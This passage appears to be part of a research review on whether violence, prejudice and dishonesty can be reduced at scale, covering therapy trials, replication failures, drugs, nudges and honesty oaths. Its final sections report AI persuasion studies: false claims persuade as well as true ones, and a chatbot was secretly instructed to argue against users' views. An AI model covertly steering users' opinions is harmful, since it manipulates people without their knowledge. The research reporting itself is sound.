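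*Thinking, Fast and Slow?* (Heller, Shah and colleagues, 2015) describes the first exercise in Becoming a Man, a programme for teenage boys in Chicago schools. One boy holds a ball, and another has 30 seconds to get it from him. Almost all the boys use force. The counsellor then points out that nobody asked for the ball. The boys usually say that asking would have failed or made them look weak, but their partners typically say they would have handed it over.

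The counsellors accept that a boy in a dangerous neighbourhood may sometimes have to fight so that others don't see him as an easy victim, and they think some boys are not assertive enough. They want each boy to work out what situation he is in before he reacts. If they succeed, his judgement improves, but his values may stay the same.

A local charity in Liberia developed a more intensive course for grown men. Groups of 20 met for three or four hours at a time, three times a week, for eight weeks. On the days in between, the two facilitators visited the men at home or at work. Most facilitators had once been criminals or members of armed groups themselves. They taught self-control and ways to handle anger, and encouraged the men to see themselves as ordinary members of society rather than outcasts.

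### Ten years later in Liberia

*Reducing Crime and Violence* (Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan, 2017) tested this course on 999 men in Monrovia, the capital. The men were 25 on average and involved in crime. Public draws decided who was offered the therapy, a cash grant of $200, both or neither. *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 833 of the men about a decade later, by which time 103 others had died.

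The main outcome combined seven measures, including theft, drug selling, fighting and carrying a weapon. The table shows how far this outcome fell compared with its level among the men who got neither therapy nor the grant.

| Offer | After one month | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Therapy | 0.25 SD | 0.08 SD | 0.20 SD |
| Therapy and $200 | 0.31 SD | 0.25 SD | 0.25 SD |
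| $200 | 0.08 SD | −0.13 SD | 0.08 SD |

*A negative number means that antisocial behaviour rose.*

Only the combination of therapy and cash had a statistically significant effect at all three points. The ten-year effect of therapy alone was not quite significant (p = 0.059). The paper's abstract calls that effect "significantly greater" than the one after a year, but the paper's analysis shows that the difference could easily be due to chance.

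Blattman and colleagues suggest that the money worked by giving the men a few months when they could afford food and decent clothes without stealing, and so had time to practise what they had learned. It can't have worked by making them richer, because most of the small businesses they started failed within a year.

After ten years, men who had received only therapy reported about one fewer theft or robbery every two weeks than the comparison group, which averaged 1.8. Almost all of the 30 scholars surveyed before these results came in had predicted that therapy alone would have no effect by then. Men who had received both therapy and cash reported 0.9 fewer. If that effect was steady throughout, each of them committed, on average, at least 200 fewer such crimes over the decade. Therapy, cash and administration together cost $530 per man, or about $2.65 for each crime prevented.

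Almost all the benefit came from the quarter of men who were the most violent and criminal at the start. Their antisocial behaviour fell by 0.91 standard deviations with therapy alone and 1.25 with therapy and cash.

All these results rely on what the men told interviewers. After the first year, researchers checked some of the answers by spending several days getting to know 240 of the men. They found no sign that men who had received therapy were hiding more than the others, but no one checked the ten-year answers this way. The programme didn't reduce deaths. About a quarter of the men who died were killed violently, mostly by mobs who suspected them of theft.

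The men who received both therapy and cash were still more patient ten years later, including in games for real money. But the researchers found no clear change in their identity or values, even though the course was meant to change both. This is good evidence that adults' behaviour can improve for a long time, but not that the men came to care more about other people.

### Becoming a Man at a larger scale

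Becoming a Man is less intensive than the Liberian course and reaches boys of about 15 rather than adults. It offers a one-hour group session each week during the school day. Heller and colleagues tested it on 2,740 boys in 2009–10 and another 2,064 in 2013–15. About half of the boys offered a place took part. In the final year of each programme, arrests for violent crime among participants fell by 45% in the earlier trial and 50% in the later one.

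The researchers could follow arrests after the programme only in the earlier trial, where the effect did not last. More of the boys graduated from high school, but that does not show that they remained less violent.

In an experiment with some of the boys, the researchers made each one believe that a classmate had treated him unfairly in a game, then let him retaliate. Those who had taken the course spent 80% longer deciding what to do but retaliated about as much as the others, so they had apparently learned to stop and think without becoming more forgiving.

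The programme's results became less consistent as it expanded. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Preventing Youth Violence* (2018) combines four trials with 9,804 boys. Two found clear benefits, one had mixed results, and in the fourth the boys did no better or somewhat worse than the comparison group. Across all four, arrests for violent crime fell by 19% to 37%, depending on which years the researchers counted, and only the 37% fall is statistically significant.

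Nobody knows why the results differed so much. The University of Chicago Crime Lab considered differences in the pupils, the schools and how counsellors ran the programme, but its data didn't fit the most obvious explanations. The programme costs about $1,850 per participant a year, and the Crime Lab's best estimate is still that it saves society two to ten times its cost. That estimate is uncertain because it depends heavily on preventing a few very costly crimes.

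### Jobs and therapy for men at risk of being shot

READI Chicago offered men in far greater danger an 18-month job and group CBT. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of the programme with 2,456 men, chosen by an algorithm, local outreach workers or staff at prisons and the jail. Before the trial, 35% of the men had survived a shooting, and they had an average of 17 arrests each. Even so, 55% of those offered a place came for at least one day.

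The trial's main outcome gave equal weight to being shot or killed, arrests for shootings and homicides, and arrests for other serious violence. After 20 months it had improved by only 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

The separate results are more encouraging. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65% among participants, but that is a fall of only about 15 arrests, and it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing several outcomes (p = 0.13). Participants were 12% less likely to be victims of a shooting or homicide but had 11% more arrests for other serious violence, and both differences could be due to chance.

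READI seems to have worked much better for men whom outreach workers had referred. Among them, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79%, and the number who were shot or killed fell by 43%. Bhatt and colleagues had preregistered this comparison. Interviews suggest that outreach workers left out men who did not seem ready to change, so the same results are unlikely among men who don't want help.

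READI cost about $52,000 per participant. Bhatt and colleagues estimate that it saved society between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant, because shootings are so costly. They preregistered this calculation too, and the saving is statistically significant. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *READI Chicago* (2023) nevertheless calls for replications, partly because the pandemic disrupted the programme.

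Chicago had 417 homicides in 2025, its lowest total in 60 years, but this is weak evidence for the city's psychological programmes because homicide fell in most large American cities. Arne Duncan, who founded a violence-prevention group in Chicago, said that results like the city's would have been impossible without more than $100 million a year from the state, according to Cities 92.9.

A similar approach has also changed how people who hold power over others behave. In a trial of 2,070 Chicago police officers, published in 2025, Oeindrila Dube, Sandy Jo MacArthur and Anuj Shah trained some of them to consider other explanations for what they saw before acting. The trained officers used force less often and made fewer arrests for minor offences. This may be more relevant to AI than the trials with young offenders, since it shows that professionals can learn to make better decisions under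 pressure. But these officers had no rival who would gain by acting faster.

### Why most prejudice experiments are hard to trust

Researchers have run many more experiments on prejudice than on serious violence, but most of the prejudice experiments are much weaker. *Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck, Porat and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 418 experiments from 2007 to 2019. In 76% of them, the programme was cheap and lasted less than ten minutes. In a third of the studies, people only imagined meeting members of another group or heard about someone else doing so.

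Smaller studies reported larger effects, which is a typical sign of publication bias. The best field experiments often found limited effects, and in several of them people treated another group better although their attitudes towards it had not improved. Paluck and colleagues wonder whether such behaviour lasts or eventually reverts to match the old attitudes. Few studies have followed people long enough to tell.

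### Conversations on the doorstep

Deep canvassing is an exception to the rule that the effects of short programmes don't last. A canvasser knocks on a voter's door, asks about the voter's experiences and listens without judging. In a conversation about transgender people, for example, the canvasser might ask about a time when others treated the voter badly for being different.

In 2014, the journal *Science* published a study reporting that deep canvassing had large and lasting effects on support for same-sex marriage. The journal retracted it after David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found strong signs that its data were not genuine. Broockman and Kalla then tested the method themselves with 501 voters in the Miami area, some of whom had a conversation about recycling instead. About ten minutes of deep canvassing reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The reduction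 was larger than the average fall in Americans' prejudice against gay people between 1998 and 2012.

Later tests also found lasting effects, but smaller ones. In 2020, Kalla and Broockman reported three experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters in seven places. Conversations about unauthorised immigrants improved attitudes by 0.08 SD for at least four months if the canvasser and the voter exchanged personal stories. Conversations with arguments alone had no effect. A campaign might win a close vote with a change this small, but it would need many canvassers and many voters willing to talk to them.

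### Football teams and computer classes

According to the contact hypothesis, members of different groups become less prejudiced when they meet as equals, cooperate towards a shared goal and have the support of people in authority. Older reviews estimated that contact reduces prejudice by about 0.4 SD. *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe, 2025) looked only at the main outcomes of preregistered experiments. In 41 such experiments with 39,623 people, the average effect of contact was 0.08 SD, equivalent to raising the share of people who give a tolerant answer from 50% to 54%. Face-to-face programmes that met all the hypothesis's conditions did no better.

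In northern Iraq, Salma Mousa worked with amateur football teams of Christians displaced by the Islamic State. She added Muslim players to some teams and more Christians to others. After a two-month season, Christians with Muslim teammates were more likely to sign up for a mixed team again, to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship prize, and to be training with Muslims six months later. But they were not clearly more willing to visit a restaurant in mainly Muslim Mosul, and their attitudes to Muslims in general did not consistently improve.

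Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren tested a 16-week computer course in a trial of 849 young men in Kaduna, a Nigerian city with a history of riots between Christians and Muslims. Classes that mixed the two religions did not make students less prejudiced, but in games with real money their students discriminated less than students in single-religion classes. This was mainly because students in the single-religion classes came to discriminate more than men who took no course. Time spent only with one's own group may therefore increase discrimination, even in a computer class.

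Lowe also finds that contact improves relations with the people someone has met more than it improves attitudes to their whole group. This is a serious weakness in a plan to reconcile whole populations, but it matters less when only a few people need to trust each other. Regular meetings between the safety teams of two rival AI companies could be useful even if their colleagues remained as suspicious of the other company as before.

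### Can a short video calm political hatred?

The Strengthening Democracy Challenge invited researchers and campaigners to propose short online activities that might reduce hostility between American Democrats and Republicans. The organisers chose 25 of the 252 proposals, and Jan Voelkel and colleagues reported the results in 2024. Their experiment had 32,059 participants, enough to detect small effects. It compared all 25 activities at once, so the published results include the activities that failed.

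Twenty-three of the activities reduced people's dislike of the other party. Some of the most successful showed likeable people with opposing views. In one video, a beer advertisement, strangers who disagreed about politics built a bar together and then talked over a drink. Far fewer activities reduced support for undemocratic practices or political violence. The activities that worked best against undemocratic attitudes corrected people's exaggerated beliefs about the other side or showed them how a democracy can collapse.

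When the team questioned participants again two weeks later, the effects on dislike had shrunk, though some remained. In a 2025 review of 77 such treatments, Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood found that the average treatment improved feelings towards the other party by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, but the gain faded within two weeks. They also tried giving people several treatments at once or repeating them, but neither made the effect much larger or longer-lasting.

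### What would it take to reach one adult in a hundred?

One per cent of American adults is about 2.7 million people. If adult group therapy cost the same as Becoming a Man, at $1,850 per participant, a year of it for all of them would cost about $5 billion. Results for America's *Becoming a Man* puts the cost of a programme with one full-time counsellor at $115,000 a year, which would cover about 62 participants. At that ratio, the country would need about 43,000 counsellors.

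The Liberian format gives nearly the same number. If each pair of facilitators ran six eight-week courses a year for 20 men at a time, they would reach 120 men, and the country would need 45,000 facilitators. A programme with jobs and outreach like READI's would cost about $140 billion.

A government could spread the work over two years and employ half as many staff, but it would first have to find and train them. It would also have to offer places to about five million people, because only about half of those offered a place in the Chicago programmes took part.

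How much violence this would prevent depends mostly on who takes part. In Sweden, Örjan Falk and colleagues found that 1% of the population accounted for 63% of convictions for violent crime. Nobody could identify all of those people in advance, so suppose the programme reaches people who would otherwise commit 25% of violent crime.

We assume that at scale, violent crime falls by 28% among participants, the middle of the range across all four trials of Becoming a Man. This already allows for some loss of effect from scaling up, since the two more successful trials found falls of 45% and 50%. We also assume that half of the effect fades in the year after the programme. The effect of therapy with cash in Liberia faded less than this, and the effect on arrests in Chicago faded more.

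| | Participants would have committed 25% of violent crime | Participants are a random 1% of adults |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fall in national violent crime during the programme | 7% | 0.28% |
| Fall one year after it ends | 3.5% | 0.14% |

The figures for random adults are probably too high, because in Liberia the therapy did little for anyone outside the most violent quarter. A programme for the most violent people could still be an excellent investment for a city. The men in the READI trial made up less than 0.1% of Chicago's residents, but without the programme they would have made up about 6% of its shooting and homicide victims.

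The effect on national values would be close to zero whoever took part. The largest estimate of a change in values from the Liberian trial was 0.10 SD, and it could be due to chance. Even if it were real and none of it faded, changing 1% of adults by that much would move the national average by only

0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 SD

The same calculation applies to prejudice programmes. With an effect of 0.08 SD per person, a programme would have to reach more than 60% of all adults to raise the national average by 0.05 SD, and the effect would have to last until the final person had taken part.

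A programme like READI could reduce the risk from AI if it treated the few people who might use AI for mass murder before they acted. But READI found its participants through arrest records, prisons and outreach workers who knew the neighbourhood, and someone planning to make a pathogen at home may have no criminal record and be unknown to outreach workers. The therapy also works mainly by getting people to pause before they react, and someone who spends months preparing an attack has already had plenty of time to think. Bhatt and colleagues warn that this approach may help less where killings are part of organised crime or a means to an end.

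## Which quick fixes, from moral reminders to drugs, survived repetition?

Therapy for violent men takes months and needs thousands of trained staff. Psychologists have also reported much cheaper ways to make people morally better, such as a reminder of the Ten Commandments, a short story or a hormone spray. A government could reach millions of people this way well within two years if these methods worked. Most of the famous ones failed when researchers repeated the experiments with more people, although promises to be honest have done better.

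### Reminders to be honest

In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely published an experiment that gave 229 people a chance to cheat. Some first wrote down as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember, and the others named ten books they had read in high school. Everyone then had four minutes to search grids of numbers for pairs that added up to 10. Two people drawn at random would earn $10 for each grid they reported solving.

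Half of the participants kept their answer sheets, so nobody could check their claims. Among them, people who had listed books claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average, and people who had listed commandments claimed 2.77, a difference of 0.48 SD. Participants who handed in their sheets solved about 3.1, so the reminder seemed to eliminate cheating.

In *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with 5,786 people in 25 laboratories, using a plan the original authors had approved. The main analysis used the 19 laboratories that met all the conditions or had permission to depart from them. In those laboratories, people who could cheat claimed to have solved an average of 0.11 more grids if they had recalled the commandments, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reminder did no better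 in laboratories with more religious participants.

In the replication, people who had listed books claimed only 0.15 more grids when they could cheat than when they couldn't, compared with 1.16 in 2008. A defender of the original result could reasonably argue that this left little cheating for a reminder to prevent. But people in the replication who had recalled the commandments claimed 0.24 more grids when they could cheat, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the reminder stops cheating.

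Signing a form at the top fared worse when repeated. In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues, including Mazar and Ariely, reported that people are more honest if they sign a declaration of honesty before filling in a form rather than afterwards. In one experiment, 79% of those who signed at the bottom overstated how many puzzles they had solved, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. Governments around the world tried to use the finding. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) then reported six new studies with 5,794 people, none of which found an effect. All five original authors were on the team. The closest repetition had 1,235 participants, compared with 101 in the original.

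In the 2012 paper's largest study, 13,488 customers reported their mileage to a car insurer. Kristal and colleagues also noticed that the two groups' average mileage differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed, which random assignment would almost never produce. The blog Data Colada then published *Evidence of Fraud in an Influential Field Experiment About Dishonesty*, and the journal retracted the paper on 13 September 2021, according to Many Co-Authors (2023).

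Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2023), in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, reported evidence that someone had also altered the data behind the 79% and 37%. Someone seemed to have moved several rows of the spreadsheet by hand from one group to another, and those rows showed an extreme effect in the predicted direction. Francesca Gino, the author who had collected and analysed the data, denies misconduct. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025, and in November 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight claims in her lawsuit against the university. Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*, notes that the judge did not decide whether she had committed misconduct. Gino has asked the judge to reconsider one of the claims.

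### Does literary fiction make people more understanding?

In 2013, David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported that reading a few pages of literary fiction makes people better at working out what others feel. Participants read either a literary story or a popular one, such as a detective story. In most of the experiments, they then took a test in which they looked at 36 photographs of people's eyes and chose which of four words best described each person's feelings. Readers of literary fiction scored higher.

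Maria Panero and colleagues combined three attempts to repeat this and found no effect (OnFiction, 2016). Kidd and Castano objected that some participants hadn't really read the texts. Panero and colleagues replied in *No support for the claim that literary fiction uniquely and immediately improves...* that the original pattern did not reappear even in Kidd and Castano's own preferred reanalysis of the data.

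Van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2018) had more success in *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction on Theory of Mind*, where results from 393 people largely agreed with the original. But the effect disappeared when they applied a different rule about whose answers to exclude, and the average effect across all published attempts was small and not statistically significant.

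The broader claim that reading fiction improves empathy has held up better. *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction* (Wimmer, Currie and colleagues, 2024) combined 70 experiments and found an improvement of 0.16 SD. Across all the abilities tested, the benefit was 0.10 SD when the comparison group read non-fiction. There was no significant effect on moral thinking or on how people judged other groups. Fiction may make readers slightly better at understanding others, but there is little sign that it makes them treat others better.

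### Unlearning bias and learning kindness

Calvin Lai and colleagues held a contest in 2014 to find the best quick way to reduce implicit racial bias, the kind measured by how fast people sort words and pictures. Research teams entered 17 exercises, and 17,021 people took part. Eight exercises reduced the bias. In one of the most effective, people vividly imagined a white man attacking them and a Black man rescuing them.

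Two years later, Lai and colleagues tested nine exercises on 6,321 people. All nine reduced bias immediately, but none still had an effect several hours to several days later. In 2019, Patrick Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants and found that such exercises usually changed implicit measures only slightly and hardly changed behaviour. Americans' implicit bias about sexuality did fall by 65% over 13 years, so these attitudes can change, but nobody has shown that a short exercise can produce a lasting change.

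Meditation looked more promising because researchers had measured a real act of kindness. In 2013, Paul Condon and colleagues offered some people an eight-week meditation course and put others on a waiting list. Later, each participant was sitting in the last free chair in a waiting room when an actress came in on crutches, apparently in pain. Half the meditators gave her their seat, compared with 16% of the others. But only 39 people took part, so the difference was seven people. Some of the same researchers repeated the experiment with 56 people and a meditation app, and 37% of the meditators gave up their seat, compared with 14% of people who had used an app for training mental skills.

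In 2018, Ute Kreplin, Miguel Farias and Inti Brazil reviewed the randomised trials of meditation. On average, meditation seemed to increase compassion and empathy, but not to reduce aggression or prejudice. But compassion increased only in trials where one of the study's authors had taught the meditation, or where the comparison group had merely waited. People who know they have taken a course in compassion may simply describe themselves as more compassionate. The British school trial of mindfulness found no evidence that it made pupils kinder. Meditation could still have a small benefit for adults who choose it.

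### Can a drug make people more moral?

Persson and Savulescu's two main candidates for moral enhancement were oxytocin and SSRIs. The case for oxytocin began in 2005 with an experiment by Michael Kosfeld and colleagues. *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* describes the game they used, in which one player, the investor, chose how much money to send to a stranger. The experimenter tripled the sum, and the stranger decided how much to give back. Of the investors who sniffed oxytocin, 45% sent everything they could, compared with 21% of those who sniffed a placebo. Each group had only 29 investors.

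By 2015, six studies had failed to replicate the result, according to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*. These studies had left out the original's brief meeting between the players, which could explain the failures. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including the original paper's senior author, therefore tested 677 men with and without a meeting. In 2020 they reported that the general claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed". They found a hint that it might increase trust among unusually distrustful people, but only in an analysis they hadn't planned.

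In another famous experiment, oxytocin appeared to make people far more willing to hand over their private information in an unsealed envelope. Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015), in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, failed twice to repeat this result, although their samples were too small to rule out a slight effect. The same laboratory later reviewed all its oxytocin research. It had run eight studies with 453 people and published five papers, only one of which reported a null result, even though many of the experiments had not worked. The published papers therefore made oxytocin look much more effective than the laboratory's full results did.

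The evidence for SSRIs is also thin. Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose of citalopram, a common SSRI, and offered them money in return for electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger. People on citalopram gave up about 73 pence per shock to spare the stranger, compared with about 44 pence for people on a placebo. In an earlier study of 30 people, the same drug made volunteers less likely to approve of harming one person to save several others, which is a moral improvement according to some moral theories but not others.

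No large preregistered replication seems to have tested these results as thoroughly as Declerck and colleagues tested oxytocin. But many millions of people already take SSRIs, usually for months or years, which gives a rough check on whether the drugs make people much gentler. In Sweden, Yasmina Molero and colleagues compared the same people during periods on and off SSRIs. Those aged 15 to 24 were convicted of violent crimes 43% more often while on the drugs, and older people showed no clear difference. The drugs may not have caused the increase, since people often start taking them when they are most unwell. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that SSRIs would make a population less violent.

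Trials of psychedelics have mostly measured empathy. Thomas Pokorny and colleagues gave 32 healthy volunteers psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms. The drug made them share other people's feelings more strongly but didn't change their answers to moral dilemmas. In a more recent trial with 51 depressed patients, Johannes Jungwirth and colleagues found that one dose raised this kind of empathy for at least two weeks.

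Roland Griffiths and colleagues reported longer-lasting changes. They gave 75 people psilocybin alongside a programme of meditation and other spiritual practice. Six months later, those given high doses described themselves as more forgiving and closer to others than those given a tiny dose did, and people who knew them also noticed positive changes. But it is very hard to hide a high dose of a psychedelic from the person taking it. The volunteers had also chosen to spend months on spiritual practice, so the results may not apply to people with no interest in changing.

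### Why choosing embryos would take a generation

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already have their embryos genetically tested and choose which one to implant. In principle, they could choose the embryo with the best genetic score for kindness, but no such score is accurate enough to be of much use. This is partly because kindness is probably influenced by thousands of genes that each have a tiny effect, and partly because researchers would have to build the score from people's descriptions of themselves.

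Suppose scientists developed a score that had a correlation of 0.1 with actual kindness. If a couple has five embryos, the best one will on average score 1.16 SD above the mean of the five. Siblings differ less than strangers do, so we also have to divide by the square root of 2. The expected gain in kindness is

1.16 × 0.1 / √2 ≈ 0.08 SD

A child conceived this way in 2027 would be born by 2028, turn 18 by 2046 and reach 30 in about 2058. Even if every baby born from 2028 onwards came from a selected embryo, these children would make up about 18% of adults in 2057, assuming that each year group is 1.5% of the adult population. The average gain across all adults would be about 0.015 SD. In reality, only about 3% of British babies are born through IVF. A more accurate score would raise the gain, but the children would still take 18 years to become adults.

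### How often do published findings hold up?

The findings above are famous partly because they were surprising, so they may be less reliable than most. Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues chose experiments more systematically for *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018). They repeated 21 experiments that the two journals had published between 2010 and 2015, including the one on literary fiction, which failed to replicate. In all, eight of the 21 failed, and the effects were on average about 50% smaller than in the original studies, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018).

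The 13 effects that replicated kept about three quarters of their original size, while the eight that failed averaged almost zero, so it would be wrong to treat the typical published effect as half as large. A government that pays for a programme on the strength of one good study therefore has perhaps a 60% chance of getting most of the benefit and a 40% chance of getting nothing. Researchers who bet on the results were very good at predicting which experiments would fail, so asking experts before spending the money could improve the odds.

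Results were similar in other fields and in later projects. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016) reports that 11 of 18 experiments replicated. Effects in the replications averaged 66% of the original size, according to Retraction Watch's *More than half of top-tier economics papers are replicable, study finds* (2016). In 2024, Felix Holzmeister and colleagues repeated 26 online experiments and found that 54% replicated, with effects averaging 45% of the original size. In the largest project so far, published in 2026, about half of 164 papers replicated.

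These projects mostly tested papers from before 2019, so newer research may be more reliable. In a 2023 paper, four laboratories reported that 86% of their replications succeeded when the original studies had used large samples and preregistration. But the journal retracted the paper in 2024, partly because the laboratories had wrongly said they preregistered all of their analyses. Preregistration and large samples should still help, but we can't use that paper to estimate how much.

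### What is left of a published effect?

Nudges provide the best numbers for working out how much of a published effect would survive in practice. DellaVigna and Linos attribute to selective publication about 70% of the gap between the 8.7 percentage points in journal articles and the 1.4 points in nudge units' trials. The gap is 7.3 points, so correcting for publication bias lowers the published effect to

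8.7 − 0.7 × 7.3 ≈ 3.6 points

Ordinary delivery by a nudge unit then lowers it to 1.4 points. If half of that fades within a year, which is only an assumption, 0.7 points remain.

| Stage | Extra people who act, per 1,000 |
|---|---:|
| In journal articles | 87 |
| After correcting for publication bias | 36 |
| When nudge units deliver it | 14 |
| A year later | 7 |

The loss from scaling up may be smaller than the table suggests, because nudge units and academics didn't test quite the same kinds of nudge. But a plan based on the journal figure would overestimate the effect about twelvefold. Suppose an AI company with 5,000 employees used a nudge to get more of them to report safety problems. Based on the journal articles, it would expect 435 extra people to speak up, but after a year it might have 35. The nudge could still be worthwhile, because it costs very little and one report might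 reveal a serious fault.

Researchers disagree about how much to correct for publication bias. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges and reported an average effect of 0.43 SD. They estimated that the true effect was 0.31 SD if publication bias was moderate and 0.08 SD if it was severe. Maximilian Maier and colleagues applied a different correction to the same data and got 0.04 SD, which they could not distinguish from zero. The dispute is hard to settle because each method depends on an assumption about how many null results went unpublished.

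The average may also matter less than the type of nudge. Enrolling people in a pension unless they opt out changes behaviour far more than sending them a reworded letter. But someone who stays in a pension because leaving takes effort hasn't become a better person, and a default can't make people do things they strongly want to avoid.

### Promises and public sign-up sheets

Kristal and colleagues had compared signing first with signing last, which leaves open whether a promise is better than no promise. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money by sorting things quickly, reported their earnings and paid 35% in tax, which went to the Red Cross. They could lie without being punished. Before reporting, most took one of 21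 oaths, while a comparison group took none.

Ten of the oaths reduced dishonesty. According to Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior—If the Wording Is Right*, 31.3% of people were dishonest without an oath, compared with 18.5% with the most effective one, which named exactly what people were promising to report honestly. Oaths that appealed to people's image of themselves as honest had no significant effect, which is further evidence against the theory behind the Ten Commandments experiment. Oaths also worked better when people took them just before reporting their earnings than at the start of the session.

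Ordinary oaths probably do less. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports an average reduction in dishonesty of 0.13 SD across several studies, much smaller than earlier reviews found. In one of the studies, the oath made people more dishonest. If 31.3% of people were dishonest without an oath, an average effect of that size would lower the share to about 27%. Evidence from outside laboratories and online games is still weak.

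Letting other people see who helps has worked in a more realistic setting. In California, Erez Yoeli and colleagues invited residents to join a scheme that helps prevent blackouts by briefly turning down their air conditioners. When the sign-up sheets in their buildings showed names and flat numbers, about three times as many people joined as when the sheets showed only a code. This was probably because the residents cared what their neighbours thought, not because they had become more generous.

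AI companies could use both methods within weeks. Before a company releases a system, the people responsible for testing it could sign a specific statement that they had reported every dangerous result, and the company could publish their names. This might discourage small omissions by people who want to think of themselves as honest. It is less likely to stop deliberate deception, because the stakes are much higher than in the oath experiment. Participants there gave up at most a few pounds by telling the truth, while an AI company could lose billions by delaying a release.

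## Could AI speed up moral change, or reverse it?

Conversation, as in deep canvassing, is one of the few quick methods that have changed adults' attitudes for months, but a canvasser can talk to only one person at a time. If each conversation took 14 minutes, about 31,500 canvassers would have to work full-time for a year to talk once to all 270 million American adults. AI can hold millions of conversations at once, cheaply and for as long as people want. More than a billion people already use it, so it could in principle reach a large part of humanity within the two years that the shortest AI forecasts allow.

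AI can change opinions. There is much less evidence that it can make people behave better for long, and it can also make them behave worse.

### What AI conversations can change

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with an OpenAI model, which answered with evidence chosen for each person. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, even among people who held it firmly.

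The journal *Science* later warned readers about problems with the paper. The researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data, according to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and the result was much the same. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students also reproduced the finding in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. All three original authors helped extend the method to a more obviously moral subject in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues.

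AI is now more persuasive than experts, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Each tried to persuade British participants to agree with a policy. AI raised agreement by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, the debaters by 8 and the canvassers by 7.

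AI won mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, but false claims worked about as well as true ones. AI can therefore change people's opinions without improving their reasoning, which falls short of moral progress in the demanding sense.

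AI can also shift moral views directly. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One argued from fixed moral rules and the other for whatever produced the best outcome. Each group moved towards its chatbot's ethics. The difference remained two weeks later, but participants were answering the same 20 dilemmas, so some may have remembered the chatbot's arguments. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also found that moral judgements moved in the chatbot's direction for at least two weeks, but only about 50 people took part.

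AI can also help people agree without converting anyone. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues tested an AI mediator with more than 5,700 people in Britain. In each small group, members wrote down their opinions on a political question. The AI drafted a statement that it predicted the whole group would support, then revised it after the members criticised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. That advantage is modest, but there are far too few human mediators for everyone. However, rival AI developers might have to give up a lead in order to agree, whereas the participants gave up nothing.

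### How much of the effect lasts?

Some researchers questioned people again weeks or months after the conversation:

| What changed | Soon afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory (Costello and colleagues) | down about 20% | effect still present after 2 months |
| Leaning towards moral rules (Lyu and colleagues) | 0.90 SD | 0.53 SD after 2 weeks |
| Leaning towards the best outcome (Lyu and colleagues) | 0.98 SD | 0.73 SD after 2 weeks |
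| Agreement with a policy (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

*The figures for moral leanings are differences between the two chatbots' groups.*

The effect faded most in the longest follow-up, where only about a seventh of it remained. AI still did better than the human persuaders, whose effect had become too small to detect. The two-month result on conspiracy theories is more encouraging, but it comes from only the first of the experiments. People may also hold on to a corrected fact longer than a new opinion about policy.

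Researchers paid people to have all these conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, some participants had a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used an ordinary version and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

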